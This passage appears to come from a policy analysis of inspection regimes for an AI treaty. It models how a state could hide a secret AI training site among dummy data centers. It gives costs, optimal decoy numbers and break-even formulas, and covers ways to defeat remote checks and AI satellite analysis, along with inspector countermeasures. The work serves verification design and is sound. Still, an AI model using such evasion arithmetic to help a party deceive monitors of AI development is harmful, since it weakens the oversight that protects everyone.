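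In Ukraine, the obstacles to inspection are partly physical. RUSI's *Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine Tests Global Norms to Breaking Point* notes that inspectors could not work along the front without a ceasefire, and that whoever was responsible would probably destroy evidence before inspectors arrived. A data center far from any fighting would not have the first problem.

These governments had already made their accusations in public, so fear of giving offense cannot explain much of the record. A lack of precise information may explain some of it, because a government can believe that a country has a weapons program without knowing the program's location. But the governments that bombed Syria knew the exact locations of their targets. An inspection would have added the risk of finding nothing, which an accusation alone does not carry.

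Syria also shows that a clean result may not end suspicion. OPCW inspectors had visited Barzah, one of the three sites, twice in 2017 under a separate decision of the Executive Council and reported no treaty violations. The United States and its allies still attacked it with 76 missiles. Greengarden suggests Syria could have removed evidence before the first visit, which Syria had delayed for several weeks. A government that expects to discount a clean result has little reason to accept the diplomatic difficulties of requesting an inspection.

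Other kinds of investigation have partly filled the gap. The OPCW has sent teams to Syria, Ukraine, Britain and several other countries, sometimes because a member that believed it had been attacked asked for help. This would rarely work for a data center, because secretly training an AI model, unlike a chemical attack, leaves no victim who can invite inspectors in.

If members of an AI agreement were equally reluctant to inspect, there would be few inspections for dummies to waste. The hidden site would then be fairly safe even without dummies.

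### Three visits or seven

In the 1963 test-ban talks, the Soviet Union offered three visits a year and the United States asked for seven, and both numbers were political judgments. Money would not explain a similar gap in an AI agreement, since four more visits a year to data centers would cost about $0.4 million to $6.4 million by the earlier estimates. Daley notes that the two sides in 1963 also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty.

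Technical evidence could narrow the argument over numbers but not settle it. For example, an explosion in a large enough underground cavity produces a weaker seismic signal. Daley explains that this way of hiding a test was real, but its practical value depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces it would leave. Opponents of a test ban could choose the assumptions most favorable to a cheat and say that no level of inspection was enough, while supporters could stress how hard the method would be to carry out.

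Dummies could have the same role in talks on AI, even if nobody had built one. A government that wanted more visits could argue that 20 dummies would use up any small quota. Its rival could answer that so many visits would amount to spying on its data centers. Daley expects such arguments to reinforce each other: fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, the restrictions leave more uncertainty, and domestic opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand still more access.

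A quota can therefore be small even when inspectors have the staff and money for many more visits. But if each side has a quota of seven visits a year and both expect to use them, a request is less of an accusation than it would be under the Chemical Weapons Convention, where the first request for a challenge inspection would be a major international event.

### Who bears the cost

The diplomatic cost of an inspection has four main parts. Agreeing to visits in advance lowers some of them and may raise others.

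| Part of the cost | Who bears it | Effect of agreeing to visits in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Concessions in return for access | The state that wants the visit | Little or no payment for each visit, but more bargaining when states draft the treaty |
| Exposed intelligence sources | The requesting state and its informants | Higher if a request has to include evidence |
| Reciprocal demands | The requesting state and its companies | The other side gains a legal right to make them |
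| Embarrassment at finding nothing | The requesting government and, to a lesser extent, the inspectors | Lower if visits are routine, but still high if they are rare |

The owner of a dummy receives whatever the other side pays for access, so a concession both raises the cost of the inspection and lowers the net cost of the dummy. The Kumchang-ri estimate of $36 million to $300 million per visit applies only where a state has not already agreed to let inspectors in. Under a treaty like the Chemical Weapons Convention, the payment should be close to zero, but the host can still delay the inspection by disputing the boundary of the site for much of the 108 hours. During this period the host has to record the vehicles that leave, and once the inspectors reach the boundary they can check vehicles themselves.

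Prior consent also has to work in practice. In 2025, 51 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had not told the OPCW which airport or other entry point its inspectors should use, and 20 had given no usable information about visas. The OPCW warned that such gaps could seriously affect its ability to respond quickly. A deceiver could leave the same paperwork unfinished without openly refusing an inspection.

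**Exposed sources.** A request for an inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention has to describe the suspected violation, identify the site as exactly as possible, and include "all appropriate information" behind the concern. The OPCW then sends the request to the accused state. This reveals little if the evidence is a commercial satellite image, but much more if it comes from secret sources. In a fictional case discussed at Tucker's workshop, a factory worker had confided in a foreign doctor, and an intelligence agency had intercepted a telephone call between two managers. The accused state might be able to identify the worker from a request that included such evidence.

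A deceiver could build a dummy partly to learn from such requests. If it told one suspected informant about a dummy and the other side then asked to inspect that site, it would have good reason to think the informant was passing on secrets. The evidence in the request would also show which signals had persuaded the other side, so the deceiver could improve its next dummy. The requesting state can limit the damage by giving sensitive details to the inspectors in confidence, as Tucker describes, rather than putting them in the request. Inspections triggered automatically by monitoring data that both sides already share would not expose a secret source.

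Demands for reciprocal visits hurt an honest state more than the owner of a dummy. An empty hall contains no secrets, so the deceiver loses almost nothing by opening it. In return, the honest state might have to open a working data center that also serves companies, intelligence agencies or the armed forces. Daley warns that monitors could learn how quickly a state can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading AI developer organizes its work. If the deceiver can demand one visit for every visit to a dummy, it may gain more from the return visits than from wasting the inspectors' time.

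The Chemical Weapons Convention reduces this risk by excluding citizens of both the requesting and the inspected state from the inspection team, although the requesting state can name an observer. Inspectors must also use the least intrusive methods that will answer the question. These rules would suit data centers if both sides trusted the inspectorate, but they would offer little protection if its staff passed what they saw to their own governments.

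**Embarrassment.** After the first visit to Kumchang-ri, North Korea's official news agency said the result had put the United States in "an embarrassing position". The practical damage seems to have been small. The empty tunnels helped the Clinton administration meet the conditions Congress had set for funding the 1994 agreement, and a presidential envoy arrived in North Korea the day after the inspectors left. A government that presents a visit as a way to clear up a question, as Tucker's workshop recommended, has less to lose than one that promises to expose a violation. But that justification would be harder to repeat after inspectors had found five or ten empty buildings, particularly to a legislature paying for the visits. A government whose request looked baseless could also face a formal rebuke, since the OPCW's Executive Council can decide by a two-thirds vote that an inspection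 was frivolous or abusive.

An empty building is less embarrassing for the state that requested the inspection if it is clearly a fake. Hollow chillers and generators without engines are evidence that the host tried to deceive the inspectors, and the host has to explain why. If inspectors find an idle commercial data center instead, the requesting state has no evidence for its accusation. A deceiver that mainly wanted to embarrass its rival would therefore do better with a real building and a believable owner than with the cheapest imitation.

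## When the balance favors the deceiver

A dummy costs many times more than the visit it provokes, unless the visit does major diplomatic damage or the building earns back its cost. So dummies are a poor way to drain a rival's budget. They can still be a good way to protect a hidden site, because the deceiver then weighs their cost against the value of that site.

### Cost ratios for the four levels

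The table below uses American prices and assumes that the deceiver keeps each dummy standing for two years. Over that time, running the fans adds $1 million to $4 million to the cost of a level 2 dummy. At levels 3 and 4, running heaters at 10 to 20 percent of the normal load adds $12 million to $24 million, and level 4 also needs $4 million to $8 million for staff. The totals leave out land, guards at the lower levels and any resale value of the hall.

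An easy visit to one empty hall costs about $95,000, and a difficult visit to a campus about $1.6 million. The last two columns instead use the price of access at Kumchang-ri, $36 million to $300 million per visit. Adding the inspectors' own costs would raise those figures by at most 4 percent. Ratios below one, shown in bold, favor the deceiver.

| Dummy at 100 MW | Net cost over two years | Easy visit | Difficult visit | Kumchang-ri, low | Kumchang-ri, high |
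|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, bare shell | $27–54 million | 280–570 | 17–34 | 0.8–1.5 | **0.1–0.2** |
| Level 2, visible equipment | $33–70 million | 350–740 | 21–44 | 0.9–2.0 | **0.1–0.2** |
| Level 3, power and heat | $67–127 million | 710–1,300 | 42–79 | 1.9–3.5 | **0.2–0.4** |
| Level 4, imitation servers and staff | $73–143 million | 770–1,500 | 46–89 | 2.0–4.0 | **0.2–0.5** |
| Level 2 equipment at a hall the state already owns | $6–16 million | 70–170 | 4–10 | **0.2–0.5** | **below 0.1** |
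| Powered shell, resold at construction cost | $174 million | 1,800 | 110 | 4.8 | **0.6** |

In money alone, every dummy in the table costs the deceiver more than the visit costs the inspectors, except a building that covers its own costs, such as a profitable bitcoin mine or an ordinary cloud data center. The ratio for such a building is zero or negative in every column. Even if each visit were charged a full share of the inspectorate's standing costs, up to $10 million at seven visits a year, building the cheapest shell would still cost the deceiver about two and a half times as much as the visit.

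The powered shell may cost more than the figure in its row. Using a financial model, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay in opening would cost an illustrative 100 MW American data center more than $500 million over its life. The owner of an empty shell gives up income on that scale if it could have filled the shell with servers and customers, but much less if it had no chips to put in it.

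The high Kumchang-ri price favors the deceiver in every row. Levels 1 and 2 are close to even at the low price, but the host also keeps the payment. If $36 million of food is worth its full price to the deceiver, the ratio falls below one for any dummy that costs less than $72 million, which includes levels 1 and 2.

A return visit could carry such a price, as food can. If a visit to a dummy entitled the host to a return visit that closed a working 100 MW site for 14 days, the lost work would cost about $30 million, roughly the price of a cheap level 2 dummy.

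However, a rival would be unlikely to pay $36 million each for 20 empty halls. An agreement that guaranteed a quota of visits and made the host repay their cost would move the ratios back toward the left-hand columns, or beyond them.

### Using up the inspectors' time

A deceiver might care more about wasting the inspectors' time than their money. The closest published model is in *The Effect of Decoys in IED Warfare* (Lin and Washburn, 2010), which studies insurgents who mix fake roadside bombs with real ones to delay the patrols that clear the roads. Lin and Washburn note that a large fraction of the antitank mines in the Second World War were fakes.

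In Lin and Washburn's main example, a fake costs a quarter as much as a real bomb. The insurgents do best by spending half their budget on fakes, which is just enough to take up all of the patrols' time. Damage then rises from 0.08 to 0.10 on the model's scale. If a fake costs a third as much, the insurgents do best with no fakes. Lin and Washburn caution that these fractions depend on numbers they chose arbitrarily. They put more weight on the general finding that fakes are worth using in large numbers or not at all.

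A level 2 dummy costs 1 to 2 percent as much as a real 100 MW site, which makes it far cheaper relative to the real thing than the fakes in either example. But the deceiver would need many of them, because an inspectorate of 30 people could make 137 easy visits a year. Building 137 level 2 dummies would cost $4.5 billion to $9.6 billion.

The expensive dummies cost less for each day of inspectors' time they use up. The same 30 people could make only 11 difficult visits a year, so 11 level 4 dummies, at a total cost of $0.8 billion to $1.6 billion, would fill their year. This assumes that each dummy causes a difficult visit, with imitation servers to open and possible underground rooms to rule out.

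Unlike the road patrols, the inspecting side can easily respond by adding staff. Thirty more inspectors would cost $5 million to $8 million a year and would double the number of dummies needed to saturate the inspections. Saturation is therefore a serious threat only if the members of the agreement refuse to pay for more staff, or if the agreement limits the number of visits.

### A model of the hidden site

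Suppose one hidden site stands among *n* identical-looking dummies, and inspectors visit *q* of the *n* + 1 sites, chosen at random. Their chance of finding the hidden site is *q*/(*n* + 1). Without dummies, they would be certain to find it.

If discovery costs the deceiver *V* and each dummy costs *D*, the deceiver's gain from building dummies is:

Gain = *V* × (1 − *q*/(*n* + 1)) − *n* × *D*

Each extra dummy costs the same as the last but lowers the chance of discovery by less. The gain is greatest when *n* + 1 is about √(*qV*/*D*), and substituting that number into the formula gives a maximum gain of *V* + *D* − 2√(*qVD*). This is positive only if:

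*D*/*V* < (√*q* − √(*q* − 1))²

A deceiver can't build half a dummy. In whole numbers the condition becomes simpler: *D* must be less than *V*/(4*q* − 2).

With five visits, a dummy has to cost less than *V*/18 to be worth building. If *V* is only the $3.8 billion cost of the hidden site, the limit is $211 million. At that price, eight dummies would cost $1.69 billion and lower the chance of discovery from 100 to 56 percent. That reduction is also worth $1.69 billion, so the deceiver would break even. All four levels cost less than $211 million, as long as levels 3 and 4 don't have to draw the full normal load. Two years of electricity at that load would cost $118 million and bring level 3 to between $173 million and $221 million.

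Cheaper dummies leave a large gain:

| Price of one dummy | Best number to build | Chance of discovery | Cost of all dummies | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $33 million (level 2, low) | 23 | 21% | $0.8 billion | $2.2 billion |
| $70 million (level 2, high) | 15 | 31% | $1.1 billion | $1.6 billion |
| $143 million (level 4, high) | 11 | 42% | $1.6 billion | $0.6 billion |
| $174 million (powered shell) | 9 | 50% | $1.6 billion | $0.3 billion |

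A dummy can therefore be worth building even when it costs hundreds of times as much as the visit. But building only a few is worse than building none. With five visits, the first four dummies achieve nothing, because the inspectors can see all four and the real site. A deceiver whose dummies cost close to the limit has to build eight or nine to break even. Lin and Washburn found the same all-or-nothing pattern, but in their model it arises because fakes keep the patrols too busy to find real bombs, while here it arises because there must be more sites than a fixed quota of visits can cover.

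### What discovery costs the cheat

The result depends heavily on *V*, which could be much more or much less than the price of the site. The next table gives the highest price at which a dummy is worth building.

| Cost of discovery (*V*) | 3 visits | 5 visits | 7 visits | 20 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $100 million | $56 million | $38 million | $13 million |
| $3.8 billion | $380 million | $211 million | $146 million | $49 million |
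| $10 billion | $1 billion | $556 million | $385 million | $128 million |
| $100 billion | $10 billion | $5.6 billion | $3.8 billion | $1.3 billion |

A figure below $3.8 billion is plausible if the penalty is mild. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a scheme in which inspectors who find hidden chips either dismantle them or bring them under monitoring. A state whose chips were monitored would lose its secret program but could still use most of the hardware. Discovery also matters less once the state has what it wanted. Daley points out that the other side gets information but no warning if it catches a forbidden training run after someone has copied the finished model.

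The higher figures apply if discovery ends the agreement, brings sanctions or leads the rival to resume its own program. Daley also considers the possibility that a large enough lead in AI would give a state a lasting and decisive advantage. A government that believed this might put *V* at $100 billion or more, and the cost of dummies would then hardly affect its decision. At five visits, even a powered shell that cost $1.37 billion and had no resale value would be worth building once *V* passed about $25 billion.

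For values near $3.8 billion, the deceiver may do better by splitting the hidden computation among 20 smaller sites, which would add about $1.14 billion at the 30 percent premium assumed earlier. The best set of level 2 dummies would cost $1.6 billion to $2.2 billion, including the remaining risk of discovery. If splitting hid the computation completely, dummies would be cheaper only at about $18 million each or less. In the first table, only level 2 equipment at a hall the state already owns costs less than that.

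Splitting probably would not hide everything. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, by MIRI, a research organization that wants an international halt to advanced AI development, argues that someone would eventually report a secret network. But it considers tens of thousands of locations, each needing visits from technicians, and 20 sites would involve far fewer people. If the split sites had a 20 percent chance of discovery, splitting would cost $1.9 billion in total, about the same as protecting one site with level 2 dummies. The premium could, however, be smaller than 30 percent. Harack and colleagues make the cautious assumption that training across several data centers will lose very little efficiency.

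### When inspectors can add visits

The model treats the number of visits as fixed. *False targets efficiency in defense strategy* (Levitin and Hausken, 2009) analyzes a similar contest in which the attacker chooses how many targets to hit. The defender divides a budget between protecting one real object and building false targets that the attacker cannot tell from it.

Giving inspectors the same choice changes the result. Suppose finding the hidden site is also worth $3.8 billion to them. With 24 sites, each visit has a 1 in 24 chance of finding it, so a visit is worth up to $158 million. Inspectors would visit every site rather than stop to save the $1.6 million that a difficult visit costs. The deceiver would need almost 2,400 sites before such a visit was no longer worth its monetary cost. If a visit cost $36 million, the deceiver would need 106 sites, and at $300 million only 13.

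The deceiver's protection therefore comes from a quota on visits or from diplomacy. The deceiver has to decide how many dummies to build before it knows how large the quota will be. If it has 15 to 23 level 2 dummies and the quota is five visits, adding a sixth would force it to spend another $160 million to $220 million to restore the same odds. The extra visit would cost at most $1.6 million, and governments could agree to it long before the new dummies were ready.

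American planners faced this problem as the deceiver around 1980. The Air Force wanted to hide 200 MX nuclear missiles among 4,600 concrete shelters, so that the Soviet Union would have to attack every shelter. *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, uses almost the same arithmetic as the model here. In its example, 4,000 warheads that each have an 85 percent chance of destroying a shelter would destroy 3,400 shelters, so keeping half the missiles safe would take 6,800 shelters.

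OTA concluded that 4,600 shelters would not be enough if the Soviet Union kept adding warheads. By 1990 the United States might need about 8,250 shelters and 350 missiles. Construction would take so long that the government would have to choose the number before it knew what the Soviet Union was building. Extra visits to data centers cost much less than extra warheads did, so a deceiver who tried to keep ahead of inspectors by adding dummies would be in a worse position than the Air Force.

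### How remote checks raise the price

Inspectors don't have to spend visits on dummies they can recognize from a distance. If only a share *s* of the dummies passes the remote checks, each useful dummy costs *D*/*s*. For example, if a level 2 dummy costs $50 million to build and three out of four fail, each useful one costs $200 million.

With five visits and a *V* of $3.8 billion, level 2 dummies are worthwhile only if at least 16 to 33 percent survive, and level 4 dummies only if at least 35 to 68 percent do. Level 4 costs about twice as much as level 2, so the extra equipment is worth buying only if it at least doubles the chance of survival.

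Screening costs $7,000 to $45,000 per site, so inspectors could screen 24 sites for about $1 million at most. Levitin and Hausken (2011), in *Is it wise to protect false targets?*, study a similar two-step method. They find that, in many cases, an attacker that cannot tell real targets from false ones does better by first using minimal effort to eliminate as many false targets as possible, then concentrating its remaining resources on the targets that are left.

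Surviving inspection is difficult because a dummy's signals have to be consistent with one another. The number of fans implies a certain amount of heat, the heat implies a certain amount of electricity, and the electricity implies a certain number of chips. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Epoch AI compared six estimates of each building's total power, based on evidence such as the substations, the cooling equipment and the chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147. A dummy's signals need to match only roughly, since even a real site's evidence is a little inconsistent. But a building with enough fans to cool 100 MW and only 15 MW of electricity would have a far larger mismatch than Abilene's, which would give it away unless the owner could plausibly say that it had just opened.

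Each added check raises the deceiver's cost per undetected dummy. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a level 4 dummy has a 95 percent chance of passing a check of daylight images, an 80 percent chance of passing one of heat and electricity, and a 40 percent chance of passing one of chip records. If the checks are independent, it has about a 30 percent chance of passing all three. Even a cheap level 4 dummy, at $73 million, would then cost $240 million for each one that goes undetected, above the $211 million limit.

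The MX plan is the best-documented attempt to make real and false sites look identical. Each missile would have moved among 23 shelters, with decoys in the other 22. OTA listed ten types of physical signal that could reveal the missile, including heat, sound, magnetism, escaping chemicals and the slight tilt of the ground under its weight. The decoys would have had to weigh the same as a missile. Crews would have had to do the same work in the same time at every shelter, and even their conversation could have revealed the missile's location.

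According to OTA, one signal that the designers failed to counter could endanger the entire force, and the United States might never learn that the Soviet Union had found it. OTA could not judge whether the deception would work until the Air Force had tested full-scale equipment. A state building dummy data centers would have trouble running such a test, because it would not know exactly what the other side's satellites and informants could detect.

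A set of dummies built to one design would have the same weakness. If an analyst learned to recognize the imitation chillers at one site, they might remove all 20 sites from the list. The formula *D*/*s* still gives the average cost per useful dummy, but either nearly all of the dummies would work or nearly all would fail.

### Chip records as a screen

Chip records could be the most powerful check, but a building with no recorded deliveries could be either a dummy, which has no chips, or a hidden site, which would use chips missing from the records. Inspectors can use the records to identify dummies only when too few chips are missing to fill a hidden site anywhere.

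*Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about a proposed agreement between the United States and China, reports an AI Futures Project estimate that governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. If that is right, about 300,000 of the world's 20.2 million leading chips would be unaccounted for, enough to fill three 100 MW sites, so inspectors would still have to treat every convincing dummy as a possible real site. If tracking reached 99.5 percent, the missing chips would fill only one such site. With any better tracking, too few chips would be missing to fill a hidden 100 MW site, and inspectors who trusted the records could dismiss a dummy of that size.

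With the roughly one million missing chips that Koopmanschap and Barten expect, chip records would do little to make dummies less convincing.

### Changing the assumptions

The limits above assume that the deceiver needs to survive only one round of visits. If it must survive for two years and inspectors never visit the same site twice, it faces ten visits instead of five, and the highest worthwhile price falls from $211 million to $100 million. Over three years, it falls to $66 million. Level 2 remains worthwhile over two years and, except near the top of its price range, over three. Level 4 is worthwhile over two years only near the low end of its range, and not at all over three. If inspectors might return to sites they had already cleared, they would be slightly less effective, and the two-year limit would be about $121 million.

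A deceiver that can count the visits has another advantage. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends a classic model by Dresher in which an inspector spreads a fixed number of visits over a larger number of periods, and a cheat who can count them chooses when to break the rules. In *A Duel Involving False Targets*, a defender with a limited stock of weapons may waste them on false targets, while the attacker adjusts the time of attack as the stock runs down. Dummies could work in the same way: if inspectors used all five visits on them by September, the hidden site would be safe from inspection until January. Inspectors could prevent this by always keeping a visit in reserve.

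Inspectors would rank the sites by how suspicious they look. If the hidden site looks the most suspicious, they will visit it first, however many dummies there are. But if five dummies rank above it, inspectors who follow the ranking will spend all five visits on dummies. The deceiver could then pay up to $760 million for each of the five. Choosing some sites at random would prevent this, and Baker notes that nuclear inspectors already use random sampling to decide where and when to inspect.

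Computer security researchers have studied a similar problem with honeypots, which are fake computers that attract hackers. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2017) describes games in which the defender chooses how valuable each honeypot appears to be. In one version, the attacker can probe the targets before attacking, but the probes are sometimes wrong. Researchers can calculate the defender's best strategy in such games, which suggests that a careful deceiver would build dummies of varying quality rather than 20 copies of the most convincing one.

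**Inspectors who don't expect dummies.** The model assumes that inspectors know a site may be a dummy. *Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (2024), a model of military conflict, finds that decoys are most effective against a player who does not expect them. Against a player who does, they can at most restore even odds. Unsuspecting inspectors who found two empty halls might decide that their intelligence was wrong and give up. If they did so after two of their five visits, the highest worthwhile price would triple to $633 million.

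Some honest sites would look just as suspicious as the hidden one, as earthquakes looked like nuclear tests to seismologists in 1963, and would protect it at no cost to the deceiver. A few such sites make dummies more attractive. With four innocent sites and five visits, the first dummy lowers the chance of discovery from 100 to 83 percent, which is worth $633 million. Dummies become pointless when there are many innocent sites. With 20, the chance of discovery is already only 24 percent, and the first dummy is worth $41 million. With 50, it is worth $7 million.

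Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, and there are certainly more now. If one in twenty of them looked suspicious, using the 2023 figure, the first dummy would be worth $27 million, less than a level 2 dummy costs. The number of candidates also grows as the hidden site gets smaller, so a state with a small hidden site would have little use for dummies. This growth is why Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before other parts of enforcement do.

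Dummies could lead inspectors to a region they would otherwise have ignored. If the hidden site has only a 50 percent chance of attracting notice by itself, but is certain to attract it once dummies go up nearby, the highest price worth paying falls from $211 million to $50 million, which is in the middle of the range for level 2. A deceiver that trusted its concealment would do better to build no dummies, or to build them far from the hidden site.

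People who work at a hidden site can expose it, and dummies do nothing to prevent that. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors listed for three well-known AI models and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. The developers define contributors differently, and the lists probably leave out many employees, such as data center staff. If each person had a one in a thousand chance of revealing the program in a year, the chance of a leak that year would be 25 percent for a team the size of GPT-4's and 71 percent for one the size of Gemini's. The most worth paying for a dummy would then fall to about $158 million for the smaller team and $60 million for the larger one.

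The dummies' staff would add to the risk of a leak. At the same rate, nine dummies with 40 workers each would have a 30 percent chance of a leak in a year. If that leak exposed all nine, the limit for the smaller team would fall further, to about $110 million. Baker and colleagues expect that AI developers could need fewer people as AI takes over more of the work. That would lower the risk of a leak from the hidden site, but it wouldn't make the dummies easier to staff.

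Governments would probably use AI to search satellite images of a large country. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) discusses threats to this kind of analysis. A deceiver with similar software could test its designs in advance and build only what was needed to trigger an alert, which might be much cheaper than a full level 2 dummy. It could also look for ways to make the software miss the hidden site, which would be more useful than any number of dummies.

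False alerts are easier to fix than missed sites. At the earlier rates for analysts' time, checking 100 flagged buildings by hand would cost at most $2 million. To check for missed sites, someone would have to review all the buildings that the software had not flagged.
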